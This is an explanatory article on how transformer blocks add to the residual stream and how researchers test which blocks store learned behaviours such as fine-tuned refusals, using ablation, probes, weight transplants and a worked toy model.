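# Transformer blocks, the residual stream, and where language models store learned behaviour

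## How a transformer block works and what the residual stream is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, which consist mostly of a stack of units with the same design, called blocks or layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, describes a version with 8 billion weights and 32 blocks, and one with 405 billion weights and 126 blocks. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each block has its own. The residual stream connects the blocks. It consists of one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text, and each block in turn adds something to each vector.

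Through training, a language model learns to recall that Paris is the capital of France, add two-digit numbers, refuse some requests and reply in a certain tone. Anyone who has the weights can inspect, delete or replace one block at a time to investigate which blocks a given behaviour depends on. Knowing this could help someone correct a single fact or check how extra training changed a model's refusals. The answer depends a good deal on how researchers pose the question, largely because of the arithmetic that combines the blocks' outputs.

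### From a token to a prediction

Before a language model processes the text "The capital of France is", a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries in Llama 3). The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers, or vector, for each vocabulary entry, and each position in the text starts with a copy of the matching row. The length of a row is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. At this stage, the vector at "France" is the same as it would be in any other text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines a general transformer that adds a second vector, encoding the position, to this one. Llama 3 instead encodes position inside the attention step, by rotating some of the vectors there through an angle that depends on the token's position.

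The vectors then pass through the blocks, each of which returns the same number of vectors at the same width. After the last block, the model normalises each vector, rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. This gives each entry a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, producing probabilities that sum to one. The vector that began as "is" has become a distribution over next tokens, ideally with most of the probability on "Paris". Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Models that work this way, without a separate network to encode the input, are called decoder-only.

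### The block equations and the unrolled sum

A block has two parts, or sublayers. The first is attention and the second is a small feed-forward network, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the computation for the Llama and Qwen models they study. With $h_l$ for the residual stream as it enters block $l$, it runs:

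$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$h'_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = h'_l + m_l$$

Norm is a normalisation step. In Llama models, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The model normalises only the copy of the vector that goes into the sublayer, not the stream itself. This arrangement is called pre-norm.

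The contribution of a block is whatever it adds, $a_l + m_l$, which equals $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Substituting the equations into one another, starting from the embedding $h_0$, gives $h_1 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0$, then $h_2 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0 + a_1 + m_1$, and after all $L$ blocks

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector that reaches the final normalisation is therefore the sum of the embedding and 64 other vectors, two from each block. (Some designs replace this plain sum with something more elaborate.) For a given text, the final normalisation divides the whole vector by a single number, and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so the logit of "Paris" splits into 65 terms, one for each vector in the sum. The divisor depends on all 65 vectors, though. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks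 work internally, leave normalisation out of their notation because, they write, it mostly amounts to a rescaling for a fixed input.

A more serious limit is that the terms are not independent. The MLP in block 20 takes as input a vector that already contains the contributions of blocks 0 to 19. If a researcher deletes block 5, the sum loses that block's two terms, and the terms from the 26 blocks after it also change. So the unrolled sum exactly describes one run of the model, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if a term were missing. A block can add a large vector that later blocks hardly use, or a small one that they depend on heavily.

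The practice of treating this running sum as an object in its own right comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Researchers had usually called these vectors embeddings, but Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream". They described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all sublayers pass information to each other through it. Each sublayer first multiplies the (normalised) stream by a matrix, and at the end multiplies its result by another matrix and adds the product to the stream. Block 30 can therefore directly use what block 3 added, unless a block in between cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point roughly opposite to their input weights.

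They also pointed out that the residual stream must be crowded. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons and the stream has 4,096 numbers, so the first 16 blocks together have 56 neurons for every number in the stream. Many pieces of information have to share those numbers, which is one reason it is hard to tell what a residual stream vector contains by looking at it. The detailed findings in the 2021 paper come from toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. The additive structure also holds in full-sized pre-norm models, because it follows from the algebra, but finding out what the blocks of a large model actually pass along the stream requires experiments on large models.

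### What attention does and what the MLP does

Attention is the only step in which the vector at one position can affect the vector at another. An attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. In each head, three matrices turn the normalised vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each 128 numbers long. The head then computes

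$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{128}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

If the query at "is" has a large dot product with the key at "France", the weight $\alpha$ for that pair is close to one and the value from "France" dominates the sum. An output matrix then maps $c_i$ back to the width of the stream. The sums run only over positions up to and including $i$, so later text cannot alter the vectors at earlier positions. Yang and colleagues express this restriction, called the causal mask, by giving every later position a score of minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

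Textbooks describe stacking the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, so the attention contribution $a_l$ is itself a sum with one term per head.

The mask can strictly limit what a model retrieves, as a test on Mistral 7B shows. The first version of this model restricts attention in every layer to a window of 4,096 tokens. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit key in filler text and asked the model for it at the end. The model retrieved the key in all 72 trials in which it lay within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 in which it lay 4,098 or more tokens away. When they turned the window off without changing the weights, retrieval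 worked at every distance they tried in prompts of 8,000 tokens. In principle, the windowed model could also reach keys outside the window, because information can move up to one window further in each successive block, giving a theoretical reach of about 131,000 tokens over the whole stack. This indirect route worked in none of the 92 trials, across all their tests, that placed the key outside the window, so the trained model apparently does not use it, at least for this task.

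The MLP works on each position separately and applies the same weights at every position. If two positions happened to hold identical vectors, the MLP would add the same thing to both. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for Llama-style models, a variant called SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x]$$

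The gate and up matrices each expand the vector, from 4,096 to 14,336 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The down matrix then shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers. Many researchers treat MLPs as the place where a model stores facts.

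In the example text, the vector at "is" starts with no information about France, and no MLP can add it on its own. An attention head first has to bring it over, either from the position of "France" itself or from a position in between that has already received it. MLPs at the source or destination position may also transform the information. Recalling even a simple fact therefore involves several sublayers and more than one position.

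### Why networks add instead of replacing

Adding to a running vector was originally a remedy for a problem in training deep image classifiers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In plain networks, where each layer replaces its input, the 34-layer network had a higher error (28.54%) than the 18-layer one (27.94%). Its error was higher on the training images too, so overfitting could not explain the gap. A 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the others pass their input through unchanged, but training evidently failed to find that solution or anything as good. The paper therefore had every few layers compute a change, $F(x)$, and add it to their input, giving $F(x) + x$. A group of layers could then pass its input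 through unchanged if training pushed its weights towards zero. With this change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, at 27.88%.

A few months later the same team worked out why the addition should be left as clean as possible. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived the unrolled sum for image networks, five years before its use on transformers, and then differentiated it. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which measure how the model's error would respond to a small change in each number. For an error $E$, the gradient at unit $l$ is

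$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)\right).$$

Because of the 1 in the bracket, the error signal at the top of the network reaches every lower unit directly, however small the weights in between. If each step instead multiplied the running vector by a factor $\lambda$, the 1 would become a product of many $\lambda$s, which vanishes or explodes with depth. In a 110-layer network, halving both the running vector and the new contribution at each step raised the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, from 6.61% to 12.35%. Halving only the running vector made training fail.

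The original transformer had residual connections but put the normalisation after each addition, as $x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$. In this arrangement, called post-norm, every normalisation rescales everything that earlier sublayers have added, so the final vector is not a plain sum of contributions. Researchers later moved the normalisation to before each sublayer, an arrangement called pre-norm, because post-norm models were hard to train without a warm-up, in which the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) starts near zero and rises slowly. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm model to translate German into English. It scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without. A pre-norm model scored about 34 without warm-up, and performed nearly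 as well at its ninth checkpoint as the post-norm model did at its fifteenth.

Their explanation concerns the gradients at the very start of training. For a simplified transformer, they proved that the bound on the last MLP's gradient is independent of depth in a post-norm model but shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$ in a pre-norm model, because there the stream's squared length grows in proportion to depth and the final normalisation divides by the length. The gradients they measured in real models of different depths followed this pattern. It is less certain that large gradients cause the instability of post-norm training. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later work that attributes the instability to post-norm models' heavier dependence on what the sublayers add, which makes their output shift more at the start of training. Pre-norm has the same practical advantage under either explanation.

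### Counting the weights in one block

The number of weights in a block depends on what "block" means. From here on, a block, or layer, always means one attention sublayer followed by one MLP sublayer, and a run of neighbouring blocks is a group of blocks. Other work uses the word differently. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues used "building block" for two or three stacked layers whose input is added to their output. Elhage and colleagues call an attention layer followed by an MLP layer a "residual block", but they also use "attention blocks" and "MLP blocks". Barez and colleagues use "MLP block" for the sublayer alone, and sometimes "block" refers to a run of neighbouring layers.

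A block of Llama 3.1 8B contains seven weight matrices. It has 32 query heads but 8 heads for keys and values. Four query heads share each key and value head to save memory, so the key and value matrices are each a quarter the size of the query matrix.

| Matrix | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
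| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| **Attention, total** | | **41,943,040** |
| MLP gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| MLP up | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| MLP down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58,720,256 |
| **MLP, total** | | **176,160,768** |

A copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model weights, lists the same dimensions. It also confirms that the head size is 128 and that there are no bias terms to add to the count. Mistral 7B has the same block dimensions, and Kannekanti and colleagues report 5.637 billion MLP weights for its 32 blocks, which matches 32 times the MLP total above.

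The 32 blocks together have 6.98 billion weights. The embedding and unembedding matrices, each with 128,000 rows of 4,096 weights, add 1.05 billion, which brings the total to the 8.03 billion that NVIDIA lists on its page for the model. If the model used one matrix for both purposes, the total would be only 7.5 billion. The MLPs hold about 81% of the weights in every block. This matters for any claim about where training changed the model, because if training changed every weight by the same amount, about four fifths of the total squared change within the blocks would be in the MLPs, but this wouldn't show that the MLPs had any special role.

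### Weights, activations and further training

A model's weights are saved in a file and are the same for every user and every text. Only training or deliberate editing changes them. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and one particular text, and they last for a single run. They include the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, and each block's contribution. A prompt that tells the model to answer like a pirate changes the activations but not the weights, while training on a thousand pirate-style replies changes the weights. The prompted model and the trained model may produce much the same text. The word "stored" fits the trained behaviour better than the prompted one, but most methods for locating a behaviour measure activations, which depend on the text as well as the weights.

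Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as examples of polite refusals or medical advice. As in the original training, each step computes the error on some examples, computes the gradient of that error for every weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The base model is the model before this fine-tuning, even if it had already been fine-tuned earlier. Unless the experimenter freezes some of the weights, fine-tuning updates every block at once, even if changing only some of them would have been enough to produce the new behaviour.

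LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less memory and compute. It freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to chosen matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is $W + BA$ (usually with a fixed scaling factor), where $B$ has size $n \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is a small number such as 16. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For the query matrix of Llama 3.1 8B at rank 16, that means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Applying LoRA at this rank to all seven matrices in each of the 32 blocks means training about 42 million numbers, roughly half a percent of the model. Because the addition is separate from the original weights, an experimenter can restrict it to a few blocks, or remove it from some of them afterwards.

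When the model generates text, software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. They do not change between steps, because later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. Kannekanti and colleagues give the cache's size in bytes as $2 L H_{kv} d_h b T$, for $L$ blocks, $H_{kv}$ key-value heads of size $d_h$, $b$ bytes per number and $T$ tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B's dimensions and two bytes per number, this comes to 128 KiB per token. Computation at earlier positions reaches later ones only through these stored vectors and the choice of the tokens themselves. Each block computes its keys and values from the stream as it enters the block, so what the last block adds at a given position can affect the prediction made there but never enters the cache. The cache also complicates experiments on single blocks. If a researcher switches a block off only after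 the model has processed the prompt, the keys and values from the prompt still carry that block's influence into every token of the reply.

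## What it can mean to say that a block stores a behaviour

A behaviour is a tendency in a model's outputs. Researchers measure it as a rate or score on a stated set of prompts, such as the share of 200 harmful requests that a model refuses. Part of a network can do one thing on one dataset and something different on another, so *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) treats the dataset as part of the behaviour's definition. The paper uses "localisation" to mean only finding which parts of the network matter for the behaviour, not working out what they compute.

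Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests, and a researcher says that block 12 stores the refusals. This could mean any of the following:

1. Block 12 adds a large contribution to the residual stream when the model refuses.
2. Someone could tell from the residual stream after block 12 that the model is going to refuse.
3. Skipping block 12 stops the refusals.
4. Fine-tuning changed block 12 more than any other block.
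5. Training block 12 alone would have been enough to teach the refusals.
6. Copying the fine-tuned block 12 into the base model is enough to make the base model refuse.

Each claim calls for its own measurement, and a block can pass some of these tests while failing others.

### What each test measures and leaves open

The size of a block's contribution is the easiest to measure. The researcher runs the model on the prompts and computes the length of the vector that each block adds to the stream, usually as a fraction of the stream's length at that point. But later blocks may make little use of a long vector.

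Researchers commonly use two tools to read a behaviour from the stream. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the model will refuse, from the stream at one depth. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the stream partway through the model, to see which token it would predict there. A probe can detect information that later blocks have yet to convert into a prediction, while the logit lens shows only what is already in the form that the output layer uses. Neither tool shows which block added the information, because the stream carries forward what earlier blocks added.

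Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. If a probe succeeds at some layer, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal. An earlier layer could encode a different concept that affects both this layer's activations and the refusals. The model might also never use the decoded information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how the person categorises the object.

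A skipping experiment sets a block's contribution to zero and compares the model's score with that of the intact model. If the refusals stop, the model needed the block for something, but it may need it for every task, so the experiment should include control tasks. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) looked for the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic, in five models. With one method of finding them, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's set. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six sets, 14 of them MLPs.

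To find which block fine-tuning changed most, a researcher compares the weights before and after, or runs both versions on the same prompts and compares what each block adds. But fine-tuning also changes things unrelated to the behaviour. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) recommend a control they call a placebo. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice and another, with the same settings, on correct advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, only the first copy became significantly less likely to recommend urgent care. A change that appears in both copies is therefore unlikely to have caused the difference.

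To test whether a single block can learn the behaviour alone, one can freeze the rest of the model, train that block and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning. But success can be very weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning would put the behaviour there, as Wang and Veitch (2025) showed in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They trained a 7-billion-weight model to answer questions truthfully, restricting the changes to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Training the 16 heads in which a probe best detected truthfulness worked about as well as training without the restriction, but 16 heads picked at random often worked just as well. They then restricted the changes to a single head, trying 24 chosen at random, and five of these each did as well as unrestricted training. Each of the five can therefore carry the behaviour, though none had scored highly on the probe. *Does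 Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the related point that a successful edit at a chosen place does not show that the place is necessary for the change, or the best place to make it.

In a weight transplant, the researcher copies a block from a model that has undergone ordinary fine-tuning into the base model and measures how much of the behaviour transfers. A failed transplant is hard to interpret, because the block may rely on changes that fine-tuning made to other blocks. Even if the transplant succeeds, a different block might have transferred the behaviour too.

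### A toy model with three blocks

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much the tests' results can differ. Its residual stream has three coordinates, $g$, $u$ and $y$, which all start at 0. The output depends only on $y$, and the model shows the behaviour when $y = 4$ but not when $y = 0$. In the base model, blocks 1 and 2 write 0. Fine-tuning makes block 1 write $g = 1$ and block 2 write $u = 5$. Block 3 writes $y = 4g$ before and after fine-tuning.

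| Test | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of contribution after fine-tuning | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Change in contribution from the base model | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Did fine-tuning change the block's weights? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value of $y$ in the stream just after the block | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Final $y$ if the fine-tuned model skips the block | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Final $y$ after copying the block into the base model | 4 | 0 | 0 |

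Block 2 has the largest contribution and the largest change, but it has no effect on the behaviour because nothing later in the model uses $u$. Skipping block 1 or block 3 removes the behaviour, and only a transplant of block 1 transfers it. The logit lens, which here means looking at $y$, shows nothing until after block 3. A probe that compares the two versions of the model could distinguish them as soon as block 1 has written $g$. After block 2 it could also use $u$, which differs five times as much between the versions but doesn't affect the output.

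Block 3's contribution went from 0 to 4 because its input changed, even though fine-tuning never touched its weights. Skipping the block abolishes the behaviour, but restoring its original weights does nothing, since they are the same weights. Skipping is the relevant experiment for finding out what the fine-tuned model needs in order to run, and restoring the weights is the relevant one for finding out what fine-tuning added.

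The result of training one block alone depends on what that block can learn. If each block can only rescale or reset the number it already writes, block 1 can learn the behaviour and the others can't, because block 2 could only change $u$ and block 3 would only multiply $g = 0$ by a new number. But a real block can write in many directions. Block 2 could learn the behaviour alone if it could write to $g$, and so could block 3 if it could add a constant to $y$. All three blocks would then pass the test, much like the random heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

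Copying activations also gives different answers from copying weights. If a researcher inserts block 3's contribution from the fine-tuned model, $y = 4$, into a run of the base model, the behaviour appears because that number already reflects what block 1 did. Transplanting block 3 itself does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that replace a model's internal activations with those from another run. An activation from late in the network can restore a behaviour on its own because everything before it ran normally in the original run.

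The same caution applies to an experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues on their harmful medical model. When they replaced its residual stream at the third-to-last layer with the original model's, the rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 percentage points. The same replacement at the third layer had no significant effect. This suggests that much of the change responsible for the lower rate lies between those two layers, but it does not show that the change is in the later one, since the stream there contains the effects of all the blocks before it.

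### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In practice, researchers test sufficiency with other components also active. Block 1 of the toy model is sufficient to produce the behaviour in the base model, but only because the base model already contains block 3.

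Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. They imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the score of "Prize". Disrupting the head breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. But if the prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's normal output is not enough to bring back "Prize", because the neuron acts like an AND gate and also needs "Peace". With an OR gate, restoring either input is enough, but disrupting only one has no effect.

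A small change to the toy model produces an OR gate. Suppose that after fine-tuning, blocks 1 and 2 each add 1 to $g$, giving $g = 2$, and block 3 writes $y = 4\min(g, 1)$, which stops growing once $g$ reaches 1. Skipping either block 1 or block 2 alone leaves $g = 1$, so $y$ is still 4. A researcher who skips one block at a time would conclude that neither matters. But skipping both removes the behaviour, and transplanting either one into the base model produces it.

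Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to overdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, either rock alone would have broken it, yet it seems wrong to say that neither did. One remedy, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, is to hold part of the situation fixed while varying the rest. With the second rock out of the way, the first clearly makes a difference. For a model, this means removing blocks in combination. A model with 32 blocks has 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Mueller also recommends adding a component's signal where it is normally absent, which would reveal both blocks in the toy model.

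It is unclear how often language models contain redundancy as exact as this. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so removing any one of them has some visible effect. Backups that matter mainly when something else fails are better documented. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute heavily to the answer "Mary". Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant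 component in any measurement of single components in the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that backups switch on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they gradually weakened the signal from one or two key neurons in models that were judging statements true or false, and measured how the effects of 81 later units changed. If a unit were a backup that waited for a failure, its effect would stay the same at first and then jump. Instead, 68 of the units responded roughly in proportion to the weakening. Most of these had been offsetting the signal all along, so removing the signal also removed their opposition to it. Whether a backup switches on or opposition disappears, the drop after a removal understates what the removed part was adding. Compensation of this kind may not be universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search in four models for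 a backup to the connections that handle animacy, which found no strong, compact one.

### The objection that behaviour belongs to the whole network

A more basic objection is that a trained network doesn't store anything in a particular place. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave a classic version of this argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", true or false. Every judgement involved many weights, and each weight helped to encode many propositions. They concluded that the information was "stored holistically and distributed throughout the network", so it made no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition had played a causal role. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. The two networks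 differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the second corresponded to the extra proposition. They conceded that discovering a hidden, separable encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

Some recent work on much larger networks reaches similar conclusions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that attempts to tie a concept to a specific part of a network will typically fail, because single neurons take part in many unrelated concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that networks do not naturally divide into layers or attention heads, and that whole layers are probably too coarse a unit. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with individual MLP neurons, the sets they found were much more specific to each task, but they varied between examples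 of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the set for a typical example.

The objection is right that no block produces a behaviour by itself. In the original toy model, the behaviour needs block 1, block 3 and an output that reads $y$. Finding the important blocks also doesn't explain how they work, and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises many studies for treating the two as the same. But what fine-tuning added is a narrower question, and it can have a local answer even when the whole network produces the behaviour. The base model already had block 3, so the entire difference in behaviour between the base and fine-tuned models comes from block 1. The answer would be different if the comparison model lacked block 3. Ramsey and colleagues compared two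 networks they had trained separately, and such networks can differ in many weights for reasons unrelated to the extra proposition. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so a researcher can add or undo any part of the change and measure the result.

That result is usually a matter of degree. Let $s_0$ be the base model's score and $s_1$ the fine-tuned model's. Let $s_T$ be the base model's score after a transplant of some group of blocks, and $s_R$ the fine-tuned model's score after a researcher restores the same blocks to their original weights. Then

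$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{s_T - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}, \qquad \text{share lost} = \frac{s_1 - s_R}{s_1 - s_0}.$$

If the base model refuses 10% of requests, the fine-tuned model 90%, and the base model with five transplanted blocks 50%, the share transferred is one half. In the original toy model, both shares are 1 for block 1 and 0 for the other blocks. In the redundant pair, each block has a share transferred of 1 and a share lost of 0. If the behaviour required changes to two blocks together, each would have a share transferred of 0 and a share lost of 1.

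Both shares also tend to grow with the size of the group, and reach 1 when the group includes everything that fine-tuning changed. Suppose five blocks transfer half of the refusals. This is evidence that the behaviour is concentrated in those blocks only if other groups of five transfer much less.

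## How much each block adds to the residual stream

Two numbers describe the vector that a block adds to the residual stream: its length relative to the stream, and whether it points along the stream, against it or at right angles to it. In many language models, both numbers change abruptly past the middle of the stack. Even so, experiments that skip blocks in the same models show that the later blocks matter no less than the earlier ones.

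### Length and direction of a contribution

Csordás and colleagues define the relative contribution of block $l$ as the length, or norm, of its contribution divided by the norm of the stream that enters it. They also compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}, \qquad \cos_l = \frac{(a_l + m_l)\cdot h_l}{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert\,\lVert h_l \rVert}.$$

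The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Both measures also work for a single sublayer.

Suppose the stream at one position has 3 units in a direction that stands for "French", 4 units in a direction that stands for "city", and nothing else. Its norm is then 5. A block might add any of the following:

| Addition | Relative contribution | Cosine | Effect |
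|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in an unused direction | 0.6 | 0 | Writes a new feature |
| −3 in "French" | 0.6 | −0.6 | Erases "French" |
| 3 in "French" | 0.6 | 0.6 | Doubles "French" |
| −3 in "French", 4 in an unused direction | 1.0 | −0.36 | Erases "French" and writes a new feature |
| −3 in "French", 2.25 in "city" | 0.75 | 0 | Erases "French" and strengthens "city" |

Csordás and colleagues read a cosine near zero as writing a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing an existing one, and a positive cosine as strengthening one. The first three rows match this reading. They caution that because so many features share the stream, their directions probably overlap, so the right angles in this example may not exist in a real model. They also note that if a block erases one feature while writing another, the new one doesn't show up in the cosine. In the fourth row, the cosine is negative even though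 the new feature is the larger part of the addition. Erasing and strengthening can also balance out, as in the last row, where the cosine is zero although the block has written nothing new.

### Why late contributions are diluted

If the stream starts at zero and every sublayer adds a vector of length one at right angles to all the earlier ones, then by Pythagoras' theorem the stream's norm after $k$ additions is $\sqrt{k}$. The norm is 2 after the 4th addition and 10 after the 100th, so the 4th addition is half as long as the stream and the 100th is a tenth as long. *ResiDual* (2023) derives the same rule for random contributions that are independent and equally large on average. Its formula for how much the $k$th addition changes the normalised stream gives 0.52 for the 4th and 0.10 for the 100th.

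A block can't easily make up for this, because it reads a normalised copy of the stream and its output doesn't automatically grow as the stream does. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes this as a mismatch of scale between what a late block reads and what it has to update. Training could enlarge the weights of later blocks to compensate, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most models train with weight decay, which discourages this by pulling weights towards zero.

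Real streams often grow faster than the square-root rule predicts. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 blocks that each add two vectors, so if all 160 were perpendicular and had unit length, the stream's final norm would be about 13. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), the norm in trained transformers often grows by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the last blocks. Some of this growth may be because embeddings start out short. The rest would require contributions that get longer with depth or point in similar directions. If all contributions had the same length and direction, the 100th would be only a hundredth of the stream.

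Researchers disagree about whether this growth is a defect. The team behind the Kimi models treats dilution as a problem and replaces the plain sum with attention over earlier blocks' outputs, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. *LayerRoPE* argues that models use the growth to encode depth in the stack. In one *SiameseNorm* experiment, scaling up the starting vectors from a norm of about 2 to about 45 flattened the growth in the early blocks but worsened the model's predictions, which suggests that evening out the norms isn't enough.

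Dilution also makes the stream look similar from one block to the next, which can make most blocks seem idle. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measure this similarity with a score that ranges from 1, if the stream is equally similar at every depth, to the number of blocks, if it is unrelated from one depth to the next. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks and scores about 1.5. Perpendicular contributions of equal size would score only 1.94, and the same architecture with random weights scores about 1.1, so a low score mostly reflects repeated addition. Fifteen of the 16 models they tested scored below the value for perpendicular contributions, which they attribute largely to correlations between what different blocks add.

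Averaging norms over a text can mislead if the average includes the first position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the norm at that position spikes to 310 times its usual size in the early layers, so the average can mostly reflect a single token that carries no content.

### The change around the middle of the stack

Csordás and colleagues made most of their measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In the first half of the model, each block's relative contribution is fairly steady. Around the middle it drops sharply, especially for attention, and it rises again only in the last few blocks. Dilution alone would not produce such a drop, because under the square-root rule the relative contribution would fall smoothly, by a factor of only about 1.4 between the middle and the end.

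The cosine changes at about the same depth. It starts near zero, is mostly positive for a while, and is then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it abruptly turns positive. If the interpretation above is right, the model switches from erasing features to strengthening existing ones.

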